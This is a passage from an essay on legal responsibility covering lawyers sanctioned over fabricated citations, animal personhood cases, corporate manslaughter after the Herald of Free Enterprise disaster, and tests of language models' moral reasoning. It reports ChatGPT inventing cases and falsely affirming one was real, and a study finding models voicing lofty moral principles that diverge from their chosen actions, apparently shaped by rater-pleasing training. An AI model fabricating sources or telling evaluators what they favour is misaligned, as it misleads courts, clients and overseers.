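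All this counts heavily against the routine questionnaire but has little bearing on Glass. The study covered only people the bar had admitted, so it could not show what the few rejected applicants would have done. Its files were also incomplete, since none recorded discipline for academic misconduct. Supervisors' reports may be better evidence. In a study of 235 disciplined doctors that Levin describes, reports of unprofessional behaviour at medical school were strongly associated with later discipline. If watching people at work is more informative than reading about their past, the court should perhaps have given more weight to the lawyers who had watched Glass work for six years.

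### The clerk that invents cases

Much legal software is now in the position Glass was left in. It can research and draft, but a licensed lawyer must answer for the results. Two New York lawyers discovered this in 2023 while representing Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca because a serving cart had hit his knee. Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases showing that the claim was not too late, and it produced several that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing after checking it for style, without reading any of the cases.

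In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases, and the judge, Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. In one, the plaintiff's name and the reason for the lawsuit changed partway through. Castel wrote that using reliable AI is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must act as gatekeepers for what they file. He found that both LoDuca and Schwartz had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had made no inquiry before signing, and had falsely claimed to be on vacation to get more time. Schwartz had looked for one of the cases, failed to find it and kept quiet. As with Glass, the cover-up counted heavily against them, and Castel thought the case would have looked quite different if they had promptly admitted what had happened.

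He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and to every judge whom the fake opinions named as an author. He explained that the payment was meant to deter, not to punish. He did not order an apology, because a compelled apology is not sincere.

The English case of *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) began with a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, who cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man. She denied using AI tools, but later said she might have unknowingly relied on AI summaries in search results. The High Court thought that either she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and untruthfully denied it. Both would be contempt of court, which can mean prison. But the judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because a summary hearing could not easily settle the facts. An earlier judge had ordered Forey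 and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court cleared the centre's paralegal because she had referred everything to her supervisor or to Forey and followed instructions.

The High Court compared relying on AI research with relying on a trainee's work, since the lawyer has a duty to check both. The comparison is right about the lawyer's duty, but a trainee who invented a case would also have to answer for it. Software cannot be held responsible in this way, so the blame falls only on the lawyers and perhaps their managers. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the court told heads of chambers and law firm partners to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands these duties. In future cases, judges can ask whether they took these measures.

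### Old duties, new assistants

The American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers, had taken a similar approach in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules on which most states base their own. It applies lawyers' existing duties to their use of AI. *Competence* requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and to check its output as much as the task requires. *Candour* requires them to verify what they tell a court, including citations, and to correct anything false. *Supervision* requires a firm's managers to set policies on AI and train people to follow them, much as they would when using outside help.

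Under the opinion, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every contract in a larger batch herself. But she cannot rely on software alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim.

England has gone further in allowing legal businesses built on AI, but it still holds lawyers responsible. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm built around an AI system that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The system needs the client's approval for each step, and it does not propose case law, the task that went badly wrong for Schwartz. The firm must carry insurance, and named solicitors are accountable for whatever the system produces.

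### Could the software hold the licence?

A common argument against licensing the software itself is that nobody could discipline it. It has no money to pay a fine and no reputation that it cares about, so it doesn't meet the condition of having something to lose. A defender of machine lawyers can answer that discipline is only a means, which Castel used to deter misconduct and the California court used to protect the public. A regulator might do both by testing software for reliability, requiring insurance and withdrawing bad products from use.

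Testing is the best part of this reply. No bar could put Glass through a thousand tempting situations and count his lies, but a regulator could do something close to that with software, and would probably learn more than Connecticut did from credit records. But the California court discounted good behaviour under scrutiny, and a system may also do worse on real cases than on tests. An update may change how it behaves. A single fault can affect every client at once, so a regulator would need to find it and withdraw the product quickly.

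Insurance seems to work equally well for a machine's mistakes and a solicitor's. It can compensate a client for a missed deadline but cannot give her back a home she has lost.

Withdrawal is a less complete substitute for disbarment. It protects future clients in the same way, and it hurts the owner, who then has a reason to prevent errors. But a licence also gives the lawyer something of her own to lose, separate from her employer's interests. A debt-recovery firm might find that it collects more money when its letters overstate what people owe. A solicitor whose manager tells her to send such letters has a strong reason to refuse, because she could lose her career. Software has no career to protect. Its designers could build in a block on false figures, which might well be more dependable than Glass's conscience, but an owner who wanted the extra money could remove it.

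Software is also an unreliable source of explanations for its own conduct. Castel decided that Schwartz had acted in bad faith partly because Schwartz's explanations kept changing. The record of his ChatGPT session was probably better evidence of what had happened than his memory was. But when he asked ChatGPT whether one of the invented cases was real, the answer was yes. A court that wanted to know why the software had failed would have to ask an engineer.

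Nobody can discipline software, which is a good reason for a human to hold the licence but a weak reason to keep software from doing the work. Garfield.Law's arrangement already combines insurance and limits on the system with solicitors who can lose their careers. It will work less well if such firms grow, because a solicitor who reads a hundred letters out of every ten thousand cannot vouch for each one the way LoDuca should have been able to vouch for his single filing. She can answer for how she tested the system, how she chose the sample and what she did when she found a mistake. If she did all of that well and a client still loses money because of a letter she never saw, the insurer will pay, but it would be hard to say she did anything wrong.

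## A chimpanzee refused personhood and a ferry company put on trial

A client who loses money because of a letter no solicitor read can still sue the firm. A company is a legal person with duties of its own, and it can sometimes break them even when nobody on its staff is much at fault. In 2014 a New York appeal court refused personhood to a chimpanzee called Tommy because he, unlike a company, could not bear legal duties.

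Tommy, a chimpanzee, lived in Gloversville, in upstate New York, on property belonging to Patrick Lavery and his business. According to a later petition, his owner kept him in a small cage in a warehouse. In December 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a non-profit group that seeks legal rights for intelligent animals, applied on his behalf for a writ of *habeas corpus*, an old procedure that makes anyone holding a prisoner justify the detention to a judge. The group argued that Tommy was a person with a right to liberty, and relied on experts who said that chimpanzees are self-aware and direct their own behaviour, much as humans do. It did not ask the court to improve his conditions, and its lawyer did not claim that anyone was breaking the laws on keeping wild animals.

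The trial judge refused to start proceedings, and five appeal judges unanimously upheld the refusal.

### Rights in exchange for duties

Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, gave the appeal court's reasons. No court had ever granted habeas corpus to an animal, but she accepted that this did not settle the case, because judges have always been able to put the writ to new uses. Her main argument relied on the idea of a social contract, in which people accept duties to society in exchange for rights. Companies can be persons because they too bear legal duties. Chimpanzees cannot bear duties or be held accountable for what they do, so she thought it inappropriate to give them a legal right to liberty. She added that New York already punishes people who torture or abandon animals, and that the Nonhuman Rights Project could ask the legislature for further protections.

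Peters also relied on dictionary definitions, and one of them contained a mistake. *Black's Law Dictionary* quoted the legal scholar John Salmond as defining a person as any being that the law regards as capable of "rights and duties". Salmond had written "rights or duties", which would include a being that has only rights. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2017) pointed this out to the dictionary's editor, who marked it for correction, and the next edition has "or". Peters had other authorities, and a court may insist on duties even if Salmond did not, so the mistake does not defeat her argument. But it makes her conclusion look more like a choice and less like the settled meaning of a word.

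Human infants are the obvious difficulty, because they owe no duties and yet nobody doubts that they are persons in law. Peters wrote in a footnote that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but that human beings "collectively" have a unique ability to bear legal responsibility. On this reasoning, an infant has rights because it belongs to a species whose members can usually owe duties.

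### Persons and contractors

The group filed a new petition for Tommy and another for a chimpanzee called Kiko, and lost again. In 2018 New York's highest court declined to hear an appeal. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Fahey (2018) agreed with that decision, mainly because the group had already brought similar petitions, but he rejected the lower courts' reasoning. He wrote that nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for an infant or a parent with dementia. A being can be a moral patient, whom others can wrong, without being a moral agent. Fahey thought the lower courts had really refused because chimpanzees are not human, and that their argument about duties added nothing.

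He seems to be right. If an infant qualifies through its species, it shares with adults only the fact of being human, and its inability to owe anything has no effect on the result. Peters could instead have defended her footnote by borrowing Justice Kennedy's argument for a fixed age in the Simmons case. Courts are bad at measuring individual capacities, and a court that made disabled people prove theirs before protecting them could do terrible harm. It is much safer to protect every human being without a test, but that gives no reason to exclude a chimpanzee.

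A group of philosophers had also submitted a brief in support of Tommy and Kiko, which Andrews, Comstock and colleagues expanded into a book, *Chimpanzee Rights*. They think Peters misunderstood the social contract. In the classic versions by Hobbes and Locke, people exist and have natural rights before there is any society, and they become citizens by agreeing to a contract. Only persons could have agreed to it, so the contract cannot be what makes them persons. The philosophers conclude that Peters confused being a person with being a party to the contract, and that someone who can't sign a contract may still have rights against those who did.

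This is a good reply to Peters, but it helps Tommy less than it may appear to. For Hobbes, a natural right is only a freedom to act, and nobody has a duty to respect it. He also said that people cannot make covenants with animals. Locke thought that natural law forbids harming other people even without government, but also that animals exist for human use. The philosophers therefore need a separate argument that a chimpanzee has natural rights. They base it partly on chimpanzees' abilities and partly on the fact that American law offers only two categories, persons and things. According to YFile, a university news service, they think consistent reasoning must then classify chimpanzees as persons. Fahey preferred to avoid that choice and have courts ask directly whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty. His approach fits the view of legal personhood as a bundle whose parts can be held separately.

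### Happy at the Bronx Zoo

New York's highest court finally heard a case of this kind in 2022. It concerned Happy, an Asian elephant who had been in captivity since she was about a year old and had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 45 years. Other elephants had fatally injured her first companion, and a second companion had died after an illness. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant, Patty, because the two did not get on. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted a court to send Happy to a sanctuary.

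The court refused by five votes to two. Writing for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, DiFiore did not dispute that elephants are intelligent, but she held that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", not because they are intelligent. She also repeated Peters's argument about duties and extended it to whole species, reasoning that animals can answer to the law "neither individually nor collectively".

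DiFiore added that companies don't help Happy's case, because they are legal devices through which human beings act and they bear duties. They also can't use habeas corpus, since nobody can hold a company in custody. This last point undermines the argument from duties, because it means that companies lack the writ's protection despite owing duties. Infants, who owe none, are protected. This suggests that what matters is having a body that someone can lock up, which an elephant has too.

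DiFiore's argument about the consequences was stronger. She warned that if an elephant could challenge its confinement, lawyers would soon bring cases for pigs, dogs and laboratory animals, and she saw no clear standard for deciding which species qualify. She was also troubled that the group wanted Happy moved from one enclosure to another, when a successful petition usually leads to release. These are serious reasons for a court to leave the question to a legislature, but they have little to do with whether Happy was the sort of being who could have a right.

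Judge Rowan Wilson, in one of the two dissents, thought the argument from duties "confuses who can confer rights with who can hold rights". A right consists of a duty that somebody else owes. If a man has a right to keep others off his land, they have a duty to stay off it, and he need not owe anything in return. American law forbids people to capture bald eagles without a permit, so Wilson concluded that eagles have a right not to be captured, though they owe nobody anything and do not know they have the right.

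The eagle example is not quite enough, because a law against damaging cathedrals imposes duties on people without giving the cathedral any rights. Wilson's best answer is in a footnote, where he cites a theory that a being has a right if it has an interest of its own and the law protects that interest at least partly for the being's sake. The eagle law may exist mainly because people like having eagles. Laws against torturing dogs are easier to explain as protecting dogs for their own sake, and an elephant could benefit from a right to liberty in the same way.

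Both dissenters also pointed out that English and American judges had used habeas corpus to free slaves, whom the law regarded as property, so a court could hear a prisoner's case without first recognising the prisoner's legal status. DiFiore called this an "odious comparison". The dissenters replied that they were comparing uses of the writ, not enslaved people with elephants. The history is an answer to the objection that nothing like this had been done before. It cannot show that an elephant deserves the same treatment, because enslaved people were always moral persons, whatever the law said, and whether an elephant is a moral person was in dispute.

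The dissenters disagreed about what should happen next. Wilson wanted a trial court to weigh Happy's interest in freedom against the zoo's interest in keeping her. Judge Jenny Rivera, who wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage," thought the evidence was already sufficient and would have sent Happy to a sanctuary.

Wilson also doubted that animals are as irresponsible as the majority supposed. Dogs guard livestock, and Happy could have trampled her keepers but knew not to hurt them, which is evidence of some control and perhaps of a learned rule. But if she had trampled somebody, her keepers would have asked what had frightened her and how to stop it happening again. It would have made no sense to ask Happy for a justification. Peters and DiFiore were probably right that these animals cannot be accountable in the full sense, but they were wrong to think that this settled whether people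 could owe the animals anything.

### Five elephants in Colorado

The Colorado Supreme Court reached the same result in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), with hardly any philosophical argument. The group had petitioned for habeas corpus on behalf of five elderly African elephants, Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. The trial judge, who had to assume that the group's evidence was true, agreed on that basis that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. But Colorado's habeas corpus statute applies to "any person", and all six judges who took part in the appeal held that the legislature had meant human beings, however intelligent or social an animal might be.

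The judges' reading is slightly awkward because Colorado's general statutory definition of "person" covers companies, trusts and any "other legal entity" as well as individuals. The judges cited this definition, then relied on ordinary dictionaries to limit the word to humans. Their stronger argument was that letting elephants sue would be such a large change that the legislature would surely have made it clear if it had wanted that.

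By relying on the statute, the court avoided the problem of infants, who are persons in the ordinary sense of the word. It also decided much less than the New York judges had tried to. The judges said their question was narrow, and the meaning of one word in a Colorado statute can't settle whether elephants ought to have rights. American courts have so far rejected every petition of this kind. The law firm Duane Morris reports that Michigan's appeal court rejected another in October 2025, after looking to centuries of English common law for the meaning of "person". Some foreign judges have been more willing. In 2016 a court in Argentina granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia and ordered her transfer from a zoo to a sanctuary in Brazil.

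### A ferry with its doors open

*From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) distinguishes *inherent* from *instrumental* reasons for granting legal personhood. Tommy's lawyers gave an inherent reason, that he deserved protection for his own sake. Companies usually receive the status for instrumental reasons. It is convenient for a business to own property, make contracts and outlive its founders, whether or not anyone believes it deserves the status. But if companies take on duties in exchange, the law needs a way to hold them to those duties when people die, and English law turned out to do this poorly.

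On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, and the ship capsized just outside the harbour. Of the 539 people on board, 193 died.

The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun had been on the car deck but did not think closing the doors was part of his job. The chief officer was supposed to make sure someone closed them, but he left the deck after he thought he saw the assistant bosun coming. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and the company's standing orders allowed him to assume the ship was ready for sea if nobody had reported a problem.

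The official inquiry, led by the judge Barry Sheen, criticised all these men except the bosun, whose narrow view of his duties it regretted more than condemned. It also criticised the company, whose ships had gone to sea with open doors on at least five earlier occasions. When captains asked for a light on the bridge that would show whether the doors were closed, one manager replied that the company already paid someone to do that. Sheen found fault with everyone in management, from the directors to the junior superintendents, and said the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

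In 1989 prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. The company had changed its name since the disaster, from Townsend Car Ferries to P&O European Ferries (Dover), but it could still be charged because a company keeps its legal identity when its name or staff change. The judge, Turner, ruled that English law allowed a company to be tried for manslaughter, which lawyers had long doubted. But in October 1990 he stopped the trial and told the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two.

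### Looking for the company's mind

The prosecution failed because of a rule called the *identification doctrine*. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and a company has no mind in the ordinary sense. English judges had solved this by identifying the company with its "directing mind and will", a small group of directors and senior managers. If one of them commits a crime while running the business, the law treats the crime as the company's own. It does not attribute the acts or thoughts of more junior employees to the company in this way.

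A case against Tesco shows how narrow the group is. In 1969 one of its supermarkets advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelves, because the store manager had not checked them. The House of Lords decided in 1971 that Tesco was not guilty. The manager ran one shop among hundreds and was not part of the company's directing mind, so his carelessness did not count as the company's.

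To convict the ferry company, prosecutors therefore had to prove that someone at the top was personally guilty of manslaughter. The law then required them to show that he had been reckless about an obvious and serious risk. Turner found too little evidence that the risk of sailing with open doors would have been obvious to a reasonable person in the senior men's positions. The sailors who made the most direct mistakes were too junior for their guilt to count as the company's.

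Prosecutors could not add the smaller faults together either. A court had rejected that approach in 1987, during a dispute about the inquest. If one director ignores a warning, another leaves a gap in the instructions and a third pushes the crews to leave port faster, each may have done too little wrong to be guilty of manslaughter. Their faults may be lethal in combination, but under the identification doctrine the company is not guilty either, because no one person is responsible for all of them.

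The doctrine was also perverse, because it was easiest to apply to small firms. The first English company convicted of manslaughter, in 1994, ran an outdoor activity centre that had sent a group of teenagers canoeing in Lyme Bay, where four of them drowned. Its managing director had ignored a written warning about safety, and he ran the business closely enough for his guilt to count as the company's. A large company could spread its decisions so widely that no senior person knew enough to be guilty, and poor internal communication made it even harder to convict.

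### What the 2007 Act changed

Parliament replaced the doctrine for this one crime with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which came into force in April 2008. Prosecutors no longer need to find a guilty individual. They must prove that the way an organisation managed or organised its activities caused a death, and that this was a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. A breach is "gross" if the organisation's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it. Senior management's role must also be a "substantial element" of the breach.

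Under the Act, a jury may consider whether attitudes, policies or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure. Sheen did something close to this when he called the company sloppy. The refusal to fit a warning light, the confusing division of duties and the practice of treating silence as a safety report would all have been evidence against the company, whether or not any director had committed a crime. A conviction would not have been certain, but the jury could at least have considered the case.

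The senior management requirement keeps some of the old problem. A company whose directors leave safety to local managers could argue that the breach happened below senior level. Prosecutors can answer that leaving safety to local managers without checking on them is itself a way of organising a business. The first company convicted under the Act, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, was fined £385,000 in 2011 after a trench collapsed and killed a young geologist. It was a very small company with a single director, so the old law might well have been enough to convict it.

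A court can also order the guilty organisation to fix the problem and publicise its conviction. It can't imprison anyone under the Act, which applies only to organisations, but individuals may face separate charges.

### Three judges and a contract

The Act made it possible to convict a company without convicting a person, but a legislature can place liability almost anywhere. It is a further question whether the company deserves blame. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued that it can in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), an article that uses the *Herald* disaster as an example. He thought that any agent, human or not, is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

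1. It faces a choice between options that are better or worse, or right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options in those terms.
3. It has enough control to choose between them on the basis of its judgement.

The second and third conditions are close to Hart's idea of understanding and self-control. Few people would deny that a ferry company meets the first, since it decides how carefully to run its ships. Whether it meets the second is much less obvious. A sceptic will say that companies don't judge anything, and that "the company thought the ship was safe" is shorthand for what most of its directors thought.

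Pettit's answer depends on a puzzle that legal scholars had found in how panels of judges vote. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. By law, he does if and only if he had a valid contract with the customer and broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the builder break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
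| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. Two of the three judges think there was a contract, two think the builder broke it, and two think he owes nothing. If the court votes only on the final question, the builder wins, but the court cannot give reasons for its decision, because most of its members think there was a contract and most think he broke it, which together would make him liable. If it votes on those two premises and applies the law, it must order him to pay, although most of its members believe he shouldn't.

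A group that wants to act consistently over time, and to explain itself to others, therefore sometimes has to hold a view that most of its members reject. Pettit concluded that such a group has a mind of its own. The group's judgements depend entirely on those of its members, but nobody can work out what the group thinks about a question by counting how many members agree.

An invented example shows why this matters for blame. Three directors must decide whether a ship should sail. Company rules allow it if the hull is sound, the crew is large enough and the weather is safe, and the board votes on each point separately. One director doubts the hull, another the crew and the third the weather. Each point passes by two votes to one, so the ship sails and sinks. Every director can truthfully say he thought the ship should stay in port. It would be strange to conclude that nobody made a bad decision,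 since the board plainly did.

The directors still bear some blame, because they chose to vote in this way and any of them could have pointed out that all three were against sailing. But their personal fault may be quite small, as it may be for each person in a badly run company. Pettit thought that if we blamed only individuals, the total blame would often be less than the harm deserves. People could also exploit this by organising themselves so that no one person was ever guilty of much.

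The puzzle fits the *Herald* only loosely, because nobody voted on the bow doors. Pettit's discussion of his third condition, control, fits better. He compared a company to a closed flask of water heated until it bursts. One molecule cracks the glass by striking its weak point, but the heat had made it nearly certain that some molecule would. Similarly, the assistant bosun's sleep explains why the ferry sailed with open doors that evening, and the company's arrangements explain why one of its ships was likely to do so eventually. The two explanations are compatible, so the company and the crew can both be to blame.

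### Companies and teenagers

Some organisations fall short of Pettit's conditions. They may have no procedure for considering whether a plan is wrong, or no way of passing a safety worry up to someone who could act on it. Pettit thought there can still be a good reason to hold them responsible, as there is with teenagers. Parents may tell a son that they will hold him responsible for looking after the house, while privately doubting that he is ready, because this helps him become ready. In the same way, blaming a company for what it does gives its members a reason to set up the checks and lines of communication that would let it control its conduct.

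Strawson noticed this compromise in the parents of young children. It also suggests why the failure of the *Herald* trial mattered beyond that company. When large firms knew that bad organisation protected them from conviction, the criminal law gave them a reason not to improve it.

The comparison with teenagers has limits. A teenager who starts by fearing his parents' disapproval will usually come to care about the house, or at least about being someone others can trust. A company may instead learn only to produce safety paperwork that would impress a jury. Its managers may care a great deal, but they leave, and their successors may not care. Pettit's reason for blaming companies also concerns the future effects of blame, so on its own it can justify blaming a company that did not deserve it. That is easier to accept for a company than for a child, because nobody has to see a company suffer.

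No one has proposed that zoos blame elephants to make them accountable. Keepers can train an elephant, and the training may work very well, but it does not bring the elephant closer to being able to discuss what it did.

### Can a company feel guilty?

Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, is supposed to have complained that companies have no souls to damn and no bodies to kick. Some philosophers think this is a real obstacle to blaming them. Amy Sepinwall argued in *Blame, Emotion, and the Corporation* (2017) that when we blame someone, we want them to feel the wrong they did. A company can pay a fine and issue an apology, but it cannot feel guilt, so blaming it cannot have the effect we want. On her view, companies are not proper objects of moral blame, though the law may still have reasons to penalise them.

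Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess replied in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that guilt is important because of what it does. A guilty person recognises a wrong as her own, keeps thinking about it, wants to make amends and becomes less likely to do it again. A company could be organised to do all this. It might investigate a death without waiting for a court order, compensate the families and change how it works at some cost to its profits. Björnsson and Hess think a company that did these things because it had come to regard its conduct as wrong would have the equivalent of guilt, even if it felt nothing.

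In *I, Volkswagen* (2022), Stephanie Collins accepted that feelings matter but argued that a company can have them through its members. An engineer at Volkswagen may feel ashamed of the firm's cheating on emissions tests because of her role there, even if she did nothing wrong herself. Collins thought such feelings can also belong to the company. This seems doubtful if the engineer has no influence over what the company does next, since her shame then makes no difference to its conduct.

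Björnsson and Hess have the better reply, at least about blame. Courts and ordinary people blame murderers who feel no remorse, and usually blame them more because they feel none. Sepinwall can answer that most such people could feel guilt in better circumstances, while a company never could. But psychopaths may never be able to feel guilt, and the main reason to doubt their responsibility is that they may not understand why their conduct is wrong. If they fully understand this, their inability to feel guilt looks like a weaker excuse.

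Feeling matters more to the last of the five conditions, having something to lose. A company has plenty to lose in the sense that a fine can defeat its plans, and a big enough one can end its existence. But the loss is not bad *for* the company in the way that captivity may have been bad for Happy. Any suffering happens to shareholders, who may have known nothing about the offence, and to employees who lose their jobs. A judge who fines a company therefore always harms people too, and should consider who they are.

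### From companies to software

Christian List, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011) with Pettit, applied this account to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He used a modest definition of an agent as something that has goals and some representation of its surroundings, and acts on those surroundings in pursuit of its goals. It does not have to be human or conscious, so companies and some AI systems qualify. People have lived with powerful non-human agents for centuries, and List thought we could learn from companies how to deal with AI agents.

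Being an agent is not enough for responsibility, since a chess program pursues a goal without any idea of right and wrong. List, much like Pettit, also required that an agent be able to make moral judgements about its options and act on them. A company can do this if its procedures put moral questions before its decision-makers and ensure that the answers affect its decisions. List saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an AI system that does the same. He tentatively concluded that such a system could be a responsible moral agent and might hold limited rights and some form of legal personhood.

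He concluded from this that regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems can function as moral agents, or if someone has arranged in advance to take on the liability, or both. Such liability arrangements already exist. For example, a named solicitor answers for Garfield.Law's software. They also avoid the need to decide whether a machine has the capacities that responsibility requires.

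List treated rights separately. He doubted that companies have any experiences, and thought they should have rights only so far as those rights serve human beings. The same would go for an AI system that feels nothing. If a system ever became conscious, it might have a stronger claim to rights for its own sake, but in 2021 he considered this very hypothetical. His position is almost the reverse of Peters's view in the Tommy case that a being that could not bear duties had no claim to the right to liberty. List would let an entity bear duties without having any experiences, and would look to experience when asking what we owe it for its own sake.

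Chesterman thinks the analogy between companies and AI systems fails because a company consists of people, while an AI system is something people have made. Investigators can usually trace a company's decision to human beings, but even an AI system's designers may not understand its behaviour. He also fears that a machine's makers would use its legal personhood to protect themselves. His point about tracing decisions is weaker than it looks, because the attempt to trace them to individuals failed in the *Herald* trial. List would add that a group can reach a conclusion its members do not share, as the three judges show.

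But the example of the three judges leaves one difference between companies and machines, which is that a company's members supply its understanding. The court's verdict may surprise the judges, but each step towards it came from someone who knew what a contract was and why breaking one can wrong somebody. Because a ferry company employs people who understand that passengers might drown, the company can understand it too. In 1987 the company failed to act on that knowledge, but the knowledge was still available somewhere within it. An AI system has no members, but it has learned from a great deal of human writing about harm and obligation, which might have given it its own understanding or only the ability to produce the right sentences. List's argument shows that a machine with moral understanding could be responsible without being human, but not whether any particular machine has that understanding.

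## Language models given tests of moral maturity

In 2023 researchers at Microsoft gave a psychological test of moral maturity to seven language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. These models learn from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, and they write by repeating that prediction. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored about as high as a typical graduate student.

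The American psychologist James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test for people in the 1970s, basing it on Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. A machine can take the test just as easily, but its score may not mean what the same score would mean for a person.

### Sixty points for Timmy

Kohlberg interviewed people and scored what they said, which was slow. In Rest's test, people recognise good reasons instead of producing them. They read a dilemma and choose what the character should do, or say they can't decide. They then rate twelve considerations by importance and rank the four that matter most. Most of the considerations are each typical of one of Kohlberg's stages, but Rest included a few nonsense ones to catch people who weren't answering properly.

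Tanmay and colleagues used five of Rest's dilemmas and wrote four new ones, so that the models could not have seen them before. In one of the new ones, a software engineer called Timmy finds a bug that puts customers' privacy at risk. If he stays to fix it, he will miss his best friend's wedding. Here is an invented example of how someone might rank the considerations:

| Rank | Consideration | Stage | Points |
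|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether customers have a right to privacy that a company must respect | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Whether Timmy would be letting down a good friend | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Whether he could accept his own choice if he were in anyone else's place | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | Whether he will lose his job | 2 | 0 |

The *P-score* counts only reasons from Stages 5 and 6. Such a reason earns four points if ranked first, three if second, two if third and one if fourth, and the scorer multiplies the total by ten. This person gets 10 × (4 + 2) = 60 for the dilemma. The final P-score is the average over all the dilemmas, so if this person scored 20 on the only other dilemma, the final P-score would be 40.

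Someone who ranked the considerations at random would score about 30, because three or four of the twelve come from the top two stages. Surveys have found averages of around 20 for younger secondary-school pupils, 30 for older ones, 40 to 46 for college students and ordinary adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students. A score of 30 can therefore come from either an older pupil's considered answers or random ranking. Younger pupils score below the random level because they prefer lower-stage reasons.

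GPT-3, an older model, scored 29.84, much closer to the random score than to the sixteen-year-old's, because it often chose the considerations in the first, third, fifth and seventh positions regardless of their content. GPT-4 scored 55.68, and most of the other models scored in the range for ordinary adults. But on two of the nine dilemmas, no model beat the random score. One was about whether to report an escaped prisoner who had since led an exemplary life.

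Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, translated the dilemmas and found much lower scores in Hindi and Swahili than in English. ChatGPT did no better than chance in Hindi. That result may reflect a poor grasp of Hindi rather than of morality, but good scores in English may also owe a lot to fluency in English.

Companies have long since replaced all these models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but such scores are still hard to interpret. A person who ranks privacy rights above losing a job has usually thought about both, whereas a model might rank them that way because writers in its training data tend to praise people who talk about rights.

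### Eighty-six per cent at the top

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, returned to a method closer to Kohlberg's own and had models explain their answers. They tested thirteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, on six dilemmas: Heinz and the drug, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, a theft of food and a broken promise. They put each dilemma to each model in three ways: asking directly, telling the model to reason step by step, and telling it to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned each of the more than 600 responses to a stage.

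| Stage | Models' responses | Typical adults (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Stages 5 and 6, which few adults reach, accounted for 86% of the responses. Scores varied little with model size, prompt or dilemma. The largest models scored slightly higher than the smallest, but even Ministral 8B, the smallest of the thirteen, averaged 5.17. Asking the models to answer as a moral philosopher raised the average only from 5.20 to 5.61. The average for each dilemma fell between 5.28 and 5.61.

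In most models, the reasons broadly matched the chosen action. But some, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave reasons typical of Stages 5 and 6 while choosing actions that the researchers thought fitted Stages 3 and 4. Kasat and colleagues call this *moral decoupling*.

Kasat and colleagues explain the whole pattern as *moral ventriloquism*. After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further by having people or other models rate its answers and making highly rated answers more likely. Raters tend to like talk of dignity, rights and universal principles. Kasat and colleagues suggest that this training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads a person to it.

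### Is it ventriloquism?

The finding about language is probably right, since the responses scored high however the researchers asked. The explanation is much less certain, and the comparison with people is weak because no people answered the six dilemmas for the study. Kasat and colleagues estimated the human figures from the general literature and from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should hit. That experiment recorded their choices but did not sort anyone into Kohlberg's stages.

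The scorers were also language models. The researchers tried GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, and their average scores were nearly the same, between 5.35 and 5.47. But all three had been through the kind of training that supposedly produces ventriloquism, so they may all score lofty language too highly. The researchers admit this and suggest checking the scores against those given by people.

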